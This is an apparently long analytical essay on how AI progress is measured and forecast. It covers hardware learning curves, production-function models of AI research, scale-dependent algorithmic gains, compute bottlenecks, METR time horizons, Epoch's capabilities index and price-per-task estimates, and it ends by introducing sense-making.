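Shared targets can only partly explain why progress in chips was so regular, because the doublings had started before Moore published, and technologies without any such roadmap have improved exponentially too. Physical limits also override targets. Brooks writes that manufacturing equipment was still getting more accurate, but that transistors had become too small to divide further.

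### A test on AI research

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, bring researchers and computing into one formula, the Cobb-Douglas function that economists use for factories and whole economies:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is research output, K the stock of computing power, L the number of computer scientists and systems analysts, and A a constant that sets the scale. The exponent α is the share of output that goes to equipment instead of people. The estimate of α = 0.2 comes from the payrolls of American research firms, where about 80% of value added goes to employees. So a 10% rise in the number of researchers raises output by about 8%, and a 10% rise in computing power raises it by about 2%.

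They compared the formula with six measures of output. Papers and patents on AI doubled about every ten years over five decades. Benchmark measures, including an index they built from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset, doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. All the measures grew exponentially at roughly constant rates, and much of the data predates current AI systems. The formula accounts for 66% to 93% of the variation in each measure, though almost any smoothly rising curve would fit data like these fairly well.

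They also use the formula to explain why papers double five times more slowly than computing power. Computing power doubled every two years, or 0.5 times a year, and multiplying this by α (0.2) gives 0.1, or one doubling every ten years. But this attributes all the growth in papers to computing, although the formula also includes the number of researchers, L, with an exponent of 0.8. Any growth in L should make output double faster than every ten years. This may be why papers and patents are mostly above the formula's predictions in early decades and below them in the latest one.

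Spending is a plausible explanation for the faster growth of benchmarks. Douglas and Verstyuk assume that AI's share of all computing stayed constant, but they also report that Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022, which suggests that the share grew. If AI compute doubled every six months over that period, as one study of training runs found, then multiplying 2 doublings a year by 0.2 gives 0.4, or one doubling every 2.5 years. This matches the growth of the benchmark index. But the index also rises when researchers introduce new benchmarks, so it partly measures how active the field is.

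Cheaper hardware drove most of the long-run growth in computing power, but the faster progress since about 2012 came as AI took a larger share of the world's computers. This supports the spending view for the recent past. AI's share can't go above 100%, so this source of growth is limited.

### If spending on AI slows

If cost depends only on the date, slower spending changes nothing, and 49% a year multiplies computing per dollar by 54 over ten years. Wright's law gives a very different answer. If spending stays flat at S dollars a year, buyers get S/cost new units each year, so cumulative output grows as dx/dt = (S/a)·x^w. Starting from the steady growth in the AI chip illustration, with w = 0.44 and g = ln 2.5,

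gain in computing per dollar after t years = [1 + (1 − w)·g·t]^(w/(1−w))

This is no longer exponential. The illustration implies that spending had been growing 68% a year, since 2.5/1.49 = 1.68. The table compares that case with slower spending growth.

| Growth in spending | Gain in ten years if only time matters | Gain in ten years under Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| 68% a year | 54× | 54× |
| 20% a year | 54× | 8× |
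| none | 54× | 4× |

The learning curve probably exaggerates the slowdown, because research on chips would go on and other industries would keep buying them.

Bloom's account predicts a more gradual decline. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over about 22 doublings, so each doubling took some 14% more researchers than the one before. If their number stopped growing and this pattern held, each doubling would also take 14% longer, and the sixth would take nearly twice as long as the first. Kurzweil expects a new technology to keep growth going, but he explains the rising growth rate by people putting more resources in. With flat spending, his argument supports ordinary exponential growth at most.

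In Douglas and Verstyuk's formula for AI research as a whole, researchers are the main substitute for money. If AI compute has been growing fivefold a year, the rate for frontier training runs, and its growth slows to the 1.49× a year that cheaper chips provide, its contribution to output would fall from 0.46 doublings a year to 0.12. With compute as the only source of growth, output would then double in nearly nine years instead of about two. To make up the difference, the number of researchers would have to grow an extra 35% a year, unless AI systems made each researcher more productive, a possibility that Douglas and Verstyuk leave open.

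A slowdown in spending would provide the kind of evidence that Nagy and colleagues lacked, but it would take years to interpret. Farmer and Lafond's fit suggests a noise level, K, of about 0.32 for a technology improving this fast. After two years of flat spending, forecasts based on time and on learning would differ by a factor of 1.3, but random shocks alone could easily move the price by a factor of 1.6. After five years, the forecasts would differ by a factor of 2.7, while shocks could easily move the price by a factor of about 2.

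## Whether algorithmic gains depend on growing compute

Forecasters usually multiply algorithmic progress by growth in compute, as if the two were independent. The common estimate of 3× a year from better methods and data relies on this assumption. But better methods may help only in ever larger training runs, or researchers may need ever more experiments to find them. In either case, algorithmic progress would slow whenever growth in compute slowed, and it could not have replaced hardware as the driver of AI progress.

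### Two error curves

Suppose an old method and a new one leave the same error at some starting amount of compute, which we count as 1. With more compute C, the error falls as C^(−0.06) for the old method and C^(−0.09) for the new one. To match the new method, the old one needs C^1.5, so

gain = C^1.5 / C = C^0.5

| Compute | Error, old method | Error, new method | Compute the old method needs to match the new one | Gain |
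|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1× |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 1,000 | 10× |
| 10,000 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 1 million | 100× |
| 1 million | 0.44 | 0.29 | 1 billion | 1,000× |

An innovation like this is scale-dependent. If the two curves had the same exponent and the new method's curve started lower, the gain would be the same at every scale.

Suppose a laboratory adopts the new method, invents nothing else, and increases its compute fivefold a year. Its gain over the old method grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year. A forecaster would record fast algorithmic progress, although nobody had changed the algorithm, and that progress would end when compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version, in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A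 from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until T grows too.

### The ablation experiments

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, tests whether real innovations behave this way. The team wanted to explain the 22,000-fold reduction in compute that Ho and colleagues' trend implies for 2012 to 2023. They started with a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an older or rival version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

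Most components made little difference. Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it cut compute by a factor of 1.87, and a newer rule for updating the parameters cut it by a factor of 1.67. The factor was 1.44 for a newer way of encoding word positions and 1.17 for a newer activation function. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed compute by less than 5%.

The team also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The modern Transformer reached the same loss with 7.9× less compute. Multiplying the gains from each improvement had predicted 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlap. The team could not easily test some other changes, for which published studies suggest gains of at most 2× for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), 3× for better data and 1.6× for better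 ways of splitting text into tokens. Including these brings the total to about 76×, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at many sizes. With a floor of 1.9, the reducible error fell as C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew from 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 to 29× at a loss of 4.4. A Transformer without four of the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, so changes since 2017 have hardly affected the slope. Extending the curves to the compute of a notable 2023 model, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives this breakdown:

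| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the gain, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Hoffmann's balance of model size and text instead of Kaplan's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Later Transformer changes and mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the factors multiply. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all these changes together might save about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law gives in ten years. On these figures, someone training small models has gained less from algorithms than from chips.

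The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation to the 2023 budget covers about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, with the curves pinned to the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be 485× or 35,860×. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might have given it a steeper curve. The 3.7× is calculated from Hoffmann's formula, on the assumption that developers had followed Kaplan's advice. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* overstates this evidence in saying that the team showed conclusively that the standard model is wrong. The experiments show a widening gap at small sizes, but nobody has measured how wide it gets at large ones.

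The team's point about reference models doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models grows 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but stays at a constant 2× compared with ordinary Transformers. Even this 2× may depend on scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites one study that puts the mixture-of-experts gain at 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that puts it at 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but both studies find that the gain grows with compute.

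### What the yearly estimates measure

Anson Ho, who co-wrote the study behind the 3× figure, reviews this evidence in his Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The intervals around the pre-training estimates he collected run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. They are this wide partly because the estimates assume that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date.

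*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), by the economist Parker Whitfill, explains why this matters. The fits calculate algorithmic progress as

yearly improvement in loss with data held fixed / improvement in loss from more data

If laboratories with better methods tend to train on less text, extra text looks less useful than it is. Estimates of algorithmic progress divide by that usefulness, so progress looks too fast. Whitfill's ninefold correction comes from comparing the usual estimate with controlled experiments, which keep the algorithm fixed. It divides the exponential growth rate by nine, so 3× a year would become 3^(1/9), or 1.13×, well below the rate at which chips improve. This is a rough first estimate, and the bias could go the other way if better laboratories use more text.

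The other assumption is that better software shifts the scaling curve by the same factor at every scale. If new methods also make the curve steeper while training runs keep growing, a fit with fixed exponents attributes the extra gain to the passage of time. Computer vision results are at least consistent with this. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, the compute needed to identify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, but for 88% it halved every 0.7 months. The 88% threshold also has the fewest models and the most recent data, so rapid catch-up could produce the same pattern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* couldn't test scale dependence in language models because its starting models covered too narrow a range of compute.

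Ho concludes that the estimates mostly measure better data and the growing benefit of a few scale-dependent designs. He doubts that either explains everything. Capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

### Experiments as an input

Algorithmic progress can also depend on compute because researchers need it to test their ideas. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas that look good in small runs fail in large ones. Some ideas work only at large scale. For example, training a model to reason by rewarding correct answers would probably not have worked on a model the size of GPT-2.

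Economists express the question as the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers and research compute. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for missing compute. If it is below 1, the lack of compute soon limits progress. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and the number of researchers rises 100-fold while compute stays the same. Research effort then rises about 30-fold if σ is 2, but less than twofold if σ is 0.5.

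Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and they measured how far the firms shifted towards it:

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute)

This gave σ = 2.58, which means researchers and compute are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, so each experiment takes more compute as models grow. Under this assumption, σ was −0.10. σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

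The data can't decide between the two. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was one-third of training compute at every firm in every year. The number of frontier experiments is then constant by construction, which pushes the second estimate towards zero. The first is shaky too. With a different way of calculating compute prices it falls to 0.89, just on the other side of 1. (In a later paper, Whitfill assumes that training takes only a tenth of all research and training compute, which makes experiments nine times as large as training instead of a third.)

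That later paper is *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, which also gives a way to divide growth in time horizons between compute and algorithms. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose methods hardly vary with size. A 1% increase in training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45%. If better algorithms act like extra compute,

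growth in horizon = 0.454 × (growth in compute + growth in algorithms)

with growth measured as the yearly change in the natural logarithm. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows at 1.19 a year, and dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62. The paper estimates 1.27 for algorithms, or 3.5× a year, which leaves 1.35 for compute. So algorithms account for a little under half of the growth. The paper's interval for algorithms runs from 1.9× to 37× a year, which would put their share anywhere between a third and nearly three-quarters.

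Whitfill and his co-authors assume that algorithms improve through experiments, whose compute grows along with everything else. Algorithmic gains therefore depend on compute in their model, and halving the growth in compute would halve the growth in horizons. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, they predict that a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. When they add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still slows the growth in horizons by about 45%.

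However, this result follows from the assumption about experiments. Compute and horizons both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, and would have even if algorithms had improved for unrelated reasons. Horizons have also been doubling faster lately. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a doubling time of four to seven months. If it is now four months and compute is still growing at the same rate, the formula gives an algorithmic share of about 70%, and horizon growth has sped up without compute growth speeding up to match.

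The answer matters most for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research and speed up their own improvement without more chips. This happens in 49% of Tadepalli's simulation runs. The share is 0% among the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. But the model doesn't include limits on training or experimental compute, which could lower these figures.

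### Gains without more compute

Small models have kept improving, so algorithmic progress doesn't depend entirely on growing compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, for example, reports gains of 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over six years, from runs of at most 10¹⁹ FLOP. Those gains came mostly from data, which Gundlach's team didn't test. The gains from data and from recipes were largely independent, since adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores.

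Nanochat is another example of gains without an increase in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for 6× of Nanochat's 600-fold cost saving over GPT-2. If so, the remaining 100× over seven years comes to 1.9× a year.

Forethought made a similar calculation from an earlier version of the MIT team's results. From 2017 to 2025, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold with the actual growth in compute, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Holding compute constant lengthens the doubling time from about seven months to about thirteen, which is again a gain of 1.9× a year. Almost all of this comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, so the calculation provides little evidence about the years since.

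Efficient models from laboratories with modest budgets are weaker evidence than they seem that the frontier would advance if compute stopped growing. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, using less training compute, but it was catching up to an existing model, possibly with help from distillation. OpenAI's GPT-5 is better evidence, because it outperformed GPT-4.5 with probably less training compute. But reasoning models like GPT-5 use more compute for each answer, so some of the compute has moved from training to use.

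Gains from better training data may not carry over to large models either. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped at small compute budgets but hurt at large ones. Reinforcement learning may instead help large models more, because a model has to succeed occasionally before rewards can teach it anything, and small models often don't. Nobody has measured how the gains from reinforcement learning change with compute.

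At a fixed small scale, methods and data together have improved by roughly 1.5× to 2× a year, about as fast as chips or somewhat faster. The higher estimates probably include extra gains from growing training runs. Algorithms have therefore added to hardware progress without replacing it, though this is less certain for the largest models because outsiders can't run the experiments.

### Experiments that could decide it

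The most direct test would repeat the grid from *Pretraining progress is mostly data* at much larger budgets, such as 10¹⁸, 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP. At each budget, researchers would train models with recipes and data collections from different years, tuning each combination separately, and compare both loss and performance on difficult tasks. If the newer versions' advantage grows with the budget rather than staying constant, the gains depend on scale. At the 2023 price of about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a run of 10²² FLOP costs $25,000, so a hundred of them would cost $2.5 million.

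The grid should include an LSTM, because it would provide a strong test of the MIT team's curves. They imply that a Transformer can match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP using about 14 times less compute, and one trained with 10²² FLOP using a few hundred times less. If the advantage at 10²² FLOP were still near 14 times, the main explanation for the missing gains would fail. Some runs would also have to add reinforcement learning, which the existing grid leaves out.

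To learn whether researchers need more experiments to find the next improvement, a laboratory could randomly give similar teams different amounts of compute, then test their best ideas at full scale. A larger grid wouldn't show this. If teams with a quarter of the compute found nearly as many useful improvements, researchers could substitute for chips. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ, but the results will apply to the frontier only if the teams can run experiments close to frontier size.

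## Whether doing old tasks more cheaply means doing harder ones

Most estimates of algorithmic progress concern results that some AI system has already reached. Forecasters usually want to know when AI systems will do things that none can do today. They disagree about how much the falling cost of old tasks reveals about new ones.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes a model with a curve that shows its score on a task at each level of spending. Efficiency improves when a score the model could already reach takes less spending, and capability improves when the model reaches a score that was previously out of reach at any level of spending.

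Cheaper attempts can sometimes substitute for a new ability. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 20, and a program can check its answers. A hundred attempts will almost certainly include a correct one, so a low enough price makes the problem solvable in practice. If the model never succeeds, a lower price doesn't help. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes both cases. When a model can already solve a task by using more compute per answer, doing so often seems more efficient than further reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning has also let models do tasks that no amount of compute per answer could achieve before, largely because they learned to make good use of longer outputs. Longer outputs cost more, so new abilities of this kind tend to start out expensive.

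### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli builds the distinction into a model of AI research. He asks when AI could keep speeding up its own improvement with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, a process he calls a software intelligence explosion. Earlier models usually treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

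He divides research into tasks instead. Capability, α, is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output that AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. An AI that writes better code for the same money counts as more efficient, because Tadepalli treats quality and cost as interchangeable within a task. Let L be the number of human researchers and X the AI labour available, counted as the number of researchers it could replace. Research output R then has two upper limits:

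R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))  and  R ≤ L + X

σ measures how easily output on one task can make up for a lack of output on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and its AI can do half the tasks. However cheap the AI becomes, the company can't do more research than 5,900 people could without AI, because the tasks only humans can do limit its total output. Now suppose the AI can do 99% of the tasks, but the company's chips can only do the work of 1,000 people. The company has the equivalent of 2,000 workers at most, spread over more tasks. So making AI cheaper can't make up for a lack of progress in the range of tasks it can do, or the reverse.

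New ideas also get harder to find, so research effort has to keep growing. Tadepalli therefore asks how many doublings of efficiency come with each doubling of research effort, and does the same for the limit that human-only tasks impose. Progress keeps accelerating only if both numbers are above 1. He calls them returns:

efficiency return = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

capability return = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

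All the growth rates are yearly changes in natural logarithms. The 0.86 in both formulas is the growth in staff at leading laboratories, about 2.4× a year. In the second formula, 1.93 is the growth in time horizons, 0.46 is the share of it that Whitfill and his co-authors credit to software, and 0.39 is 1 − σ. The 1.31 measures how quickly work hours decline as tasks get longer. At that value, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. This method is indirect because nobody has published a list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has rated 378 categories of its own work but released only the totals.

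The efficiency rate of 0.92 is an average of four estimates:

| Estimate | Yearly rate (log) | Factor per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress*, open-weight models on GPQA, after removing hardware gains | 1.17 | 3.2× | 1/2 |
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training compute | 0.99 | 2.7× | 1/6 |
| Image recognition | 0.92 | 2.5× | 1/6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1.1× | 1/6 |
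| Average | 0.92 | 2.5× | |

The only estimate that concerns running models gets half the weight, because making models cheaper to run gives a laboratory more AI researchers. Tadepalli uses a range of 0.42 to 2.02, or about 1.5× to 7.5× a year. Efficiency has to grow faster than research staff, so the threshold is 0.86, or 2.4× a year. Three of the four estimates are above it, but Gundlach's is far below. A small change to any source can therefore matter. For example, using the published halving time from Ho and colleagues instead of the preprint's would raise the average to 0.98 and the efficiency return to 1.14.

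Tadepalli tested how much these uncertainties affect the answer by drawing 200,000 combinations of the six inputs from their ranges and checking whether both returns exceeded 1. The capability return exceeded 1 in 85% of draws and the efficiency return in 56%. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove, on average, 45% of the variance in the yes-or-no answer. Learning the other five inputs together would remove only 24%, and the rest comes from how the inputs combine. The efficiency rate matters most because its range is wide and the threshold lies near the middle of it. Uncertainty about how fast time horizons grow, the most quoted of these trends, hardly affects the answer.

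Both conditions held in 49% of draws, though Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He chose the ranges to span the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. Besides experimental compute, the model leaves out AI systems that choose research directions better than any person, which could help cause an explosion. Efficiency is the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of draws, a result that depends less on the exact ranges.

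### How METR measures time horizons

Tadepalli measures capability using METR's time horizons. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with bonuses for succeeding and for working fast. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times that successful people took. METR runs AI models on the same tasks and fits a curve of each model's success rate against task length. A model's horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%, though the model may need much more or much less time than that.

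In 2026 METR revised the test suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53, for a total of 228. On the new suite, the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 was 196 days (95% interval 162 to 223), slightly shorter than the seven months or so in METR's original study. Since 2023 it has been 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161). At the first rate, horizons become 3.6 times as long in a year, and at the second, 6.9 times as long. In the original study, requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% shortened every horizon but left the doubling time the same.

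The suite has too few long tasks to measure the best models well. METR estimates that 31 of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more, but people have completed only five of these. For the others, METR relies on a forecast by the task's creator or someone who knows the task. The longest recorded time is 18.5 hours. At the recent pace, a model with a three-hour horizon would pass 18.5 hours in less than a year. After that, its measured horizon depends heavily on forecast lengths and the shape of the fitted curve. A few successes or failures can then change the measurement a lot.

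Leaving out people who failed and offering speed bonuses both make the recorded task lengths too short. These biases affect the level of the horizon more than its growth rate, unless they differ between short and long tasks.

### How Epoch AI builds its capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't use task lengths at all. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains the method behind its original version, which combines scores from tests that different models have taken:

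score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be placed on the same scale without having taken the same tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. Stretching the scale or shifting every capability and difficulty by the same amount would fit the data equally well, so the researchers fixed the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

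On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models gained 0.55 units a year (interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly in a straight line. The published index rescales these numbers. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. That month Epoch AI also put the gain at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

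This comparison separates types of model as well as periods, so it is not purely a comparison of before and after. The earlier study instead searched for the date when the best models began improving faster. It found that the yearly gain rose from 0.35 units to 0.69 around April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models. This is weak evidence on its own, since the same method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But time horizons also began growing faster that year, which makes a real acceleration more likely.

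The index also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. The researchers assume that capability depends on training compute F as

C = k · ln F + b

where b stands for the quality of methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

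e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 a year

The range around this figure is 1× to 50×. Most of that uncertainty comes from k, since Llama 2 gives about 4× and Llama 3.1 about 20×.

In this formula, doing old tasks with less compute is equivalent to doing harder ones with the same compute. A rise in b that cuts the compute for an existing capability sixfold can instead add 0.3 units of capability. Growing compute 5× a year adds another 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units, for a total of 0.57, close to the measured 0.55. Tadepalli's model gives a different answer because it concerns the cost of running an AI, not of training one. Lower running costs let a laboratory run more copies of the same AI, while a saving in training compute lets it train a better one. Even for training, the equivalence holds only if capability is a single number and k stays the same beyond the models already tested.

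### Straight lines and exponentials

METR's horizons grow exponentially while the index rises in a straight line, but the two largely agree. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits a formula that links them, with the horizon in minutes:

horizon = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

The fit explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. It predicts a horizon of about 4 minutes from GPT-4's score and about 3 hours from GPT-5's. Each equal increase in C multiplies the horizon by the same factor, so a gain of 0.55 units a year makes the horizon 7.6 times longer each year, doubling it about every four months.

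Scores on a single benchmark follow yet another shape. The table shows a hypothetical series of models that starts with a 30-minute horizon, gains 0.55 units a year, and is tested on a benchmark with a slope of 4.

| Year | Capability minus benchmark difficulty | Score | Odds of a correct answer | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.55 | 10% | 1 to 9 | 30 minutes |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 3.8 hours |
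| 2 | 0.55 | 90% | 9 to 1 | 29 hours |
| 3 | 1.10 | 99% | 81 to 1 | 220 hours |

Progress appears to surge and then stall when measured by score, rise by the same amount each year when measured by capability, and grow exponentially when measured by horizon. Each description is correct in its own unit, so "AI progress is exponential" is partly a statement about the choice of scale.

A scale is more useful if equal steps on it correspond to equal amounts of something outside the test. Hours of human work fit this better than index points, since people pay for work by the hour. But longer horizons don't translate evenly into work that AI can do. If each doubling of the horizon lets AI do another 60% of the remaining work, as in Tadepalli's calibration, three doublings raise AI's share from zero to 60%, then 84%, then about 94%, so the share levels off while the horizon keeps doubling.

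A sudden change of pace doesn't depend on the scale in the same way. If the index starts rising twice as fast at some date, the logarithm of the horizon and any other smooth function of the index also start rising twice as fast at that moment. The acceleration in 2024, if it was real, is therefore more informative than whether a curve looks straight or exponential.

### The price of a finished task

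Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tried to measure what buyers pay for a given capability across the whole market. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, built a capability scale much like Epoch's from 4,605 benchmark scores, and combined it with 21,024 listed prices:

ln(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect

The month effects measure price changes at constant capability. By this measure, the price per token fell by 0.51 a year in logarithms, or 40%, from January 2025 to July 2026, with an interval of 10% to 59%. Individual models' prices fell by only 7% a year. The average listed price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from new models that were more capable at about the same price.

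The estimated fall in price depends on how far apart the scale places the models. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models showed signs that developers may have trained on the questions. When Zhu removed those six, the ranking of models hardly changed (correlation 0.998), but the fall in price slowed from 0.51 a year to 0.34, with an interval that includes zero. In a version that takes the capability estimates at face value, it slowed from 0.89 to 0.38. Two scales can rank models almost identically but space them differently, so a figure such as 14 points a year is much less certain than the order of the models.

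To get a price per finished task, Zhu multiplied each model's price by the output tokens it needed for a fixed set of tests, and calculated three series with different starting dates:

| Period | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| March 2026 to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

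The data can't show whether a completed task became cheaper or more expensive. The sign of the estimated trend depends on the time window, and no interval excludes zero. The main problem is that the company Artificial Analysis measured token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months. The first version of the paper claimed a result for price per task, but Zhu withdrew the claim in the November 2026 revision.

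Epoch AI reports a much faster decline of 13× a year, and *The Price of Progress* finds 5× to 10×. Epoch AI's figure follows the cheapest way to reach each level of performance, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set those lowest costs, too few to test that figure. The per-token figures differ partly because Zhu averages over the whole market. But Zhu finds that even the price of the cheapest token among models of above-median capability fell only 37% a year. This fits a 13× decline only if the best models need far fewer tokens than before, or if prices fell much faster in 2023 and 2024.

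All these price indices concern performance that some model has already reached. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has a measure that covers both price and difficulty. It estimates the longest task a model has at least a 50% chance of completing for less than a set fraction of the human cost. The estimate multiplies two fitted curves: the chance that a model completes a task, which falls as tasks get longer, and the chance that a completed task is within budget, which rises. Even with the budget set at 1/32 of the human cost, this horizon doubled about every three months. So models have learned to do longer tasks cheaply, and the growth in horizons hasn't come only from spending more on each attempt. The calculation may be too optimistic, because models may succeed mostly on the tasks that are cheap for them.

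### Evidence from real research work

Benchmarks and METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR rates its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", and the average task has about three. Computers score the results, the goals are clear, and the worker needs little outside context.

In November 2026 Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on work that its own staff do. None met its standard for an employee, including the two models with the highest ECI scores. This is only one organisation's standard, and models can improve a lot without reaching it. But the result shows that a top ECI score doesn't mean a model can do a research job.

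Agents that can do the engineering may still fail at the research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, presents a study from July 2026 in which AI agents worked on questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. The study covers only two cases, and newer models have come out since. In October, Owen and Bye, writing for Epoch AI on whether AI can automate AI research, still answered "not yet".

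AI as Normal Technology applies to research the same limit that programs face on parallel processors. If AI does half of a project a hundred times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the project goes less than twice as fast. Tadepalli's model has the same limit when σ is 0, meaning that no task can substitute for another. His value of 0.61 allows a nearly sixfold gain, but he took it from an economic model of automation, and nobody has measured it for AI research. Epoch AI's test doesn't yet show how fast models are approaching its employee standard. Giving each new generation of models the same tasks would show whether steady gains on the index bring steady gains in real research work.

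## What sense-making is and what a measure of it must satisfy

Sense-making is building and revising an account of scattered, partly contradictory information that people can use to explain, predict or decide. Much of research is sense-making. Researchers described how people do it long before anyone tested AI models on it.

### Data and frames

The concept of sense-making comes largely from Karl Weick, who studied organisations. According to *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*, Weick described it in 1995 as a process of finding meaning in information. Starbuck and Milliken had already proposed that people do this by placing what they see in a framework, which lets them explain it and predict what comes next.

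The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues call the framework a frame. It can be as simple as a story that would explain the facts. *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (Klein, Moon and Hoffman, 2006) says that people begin with some frame, however minimal. *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), a report for the US Army, describes sense-making as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. The frame affects which details people notice and how they interpret them. When a detail doesn't fit, people may question the frame, defend it, compare it with rivals or look for a new one.

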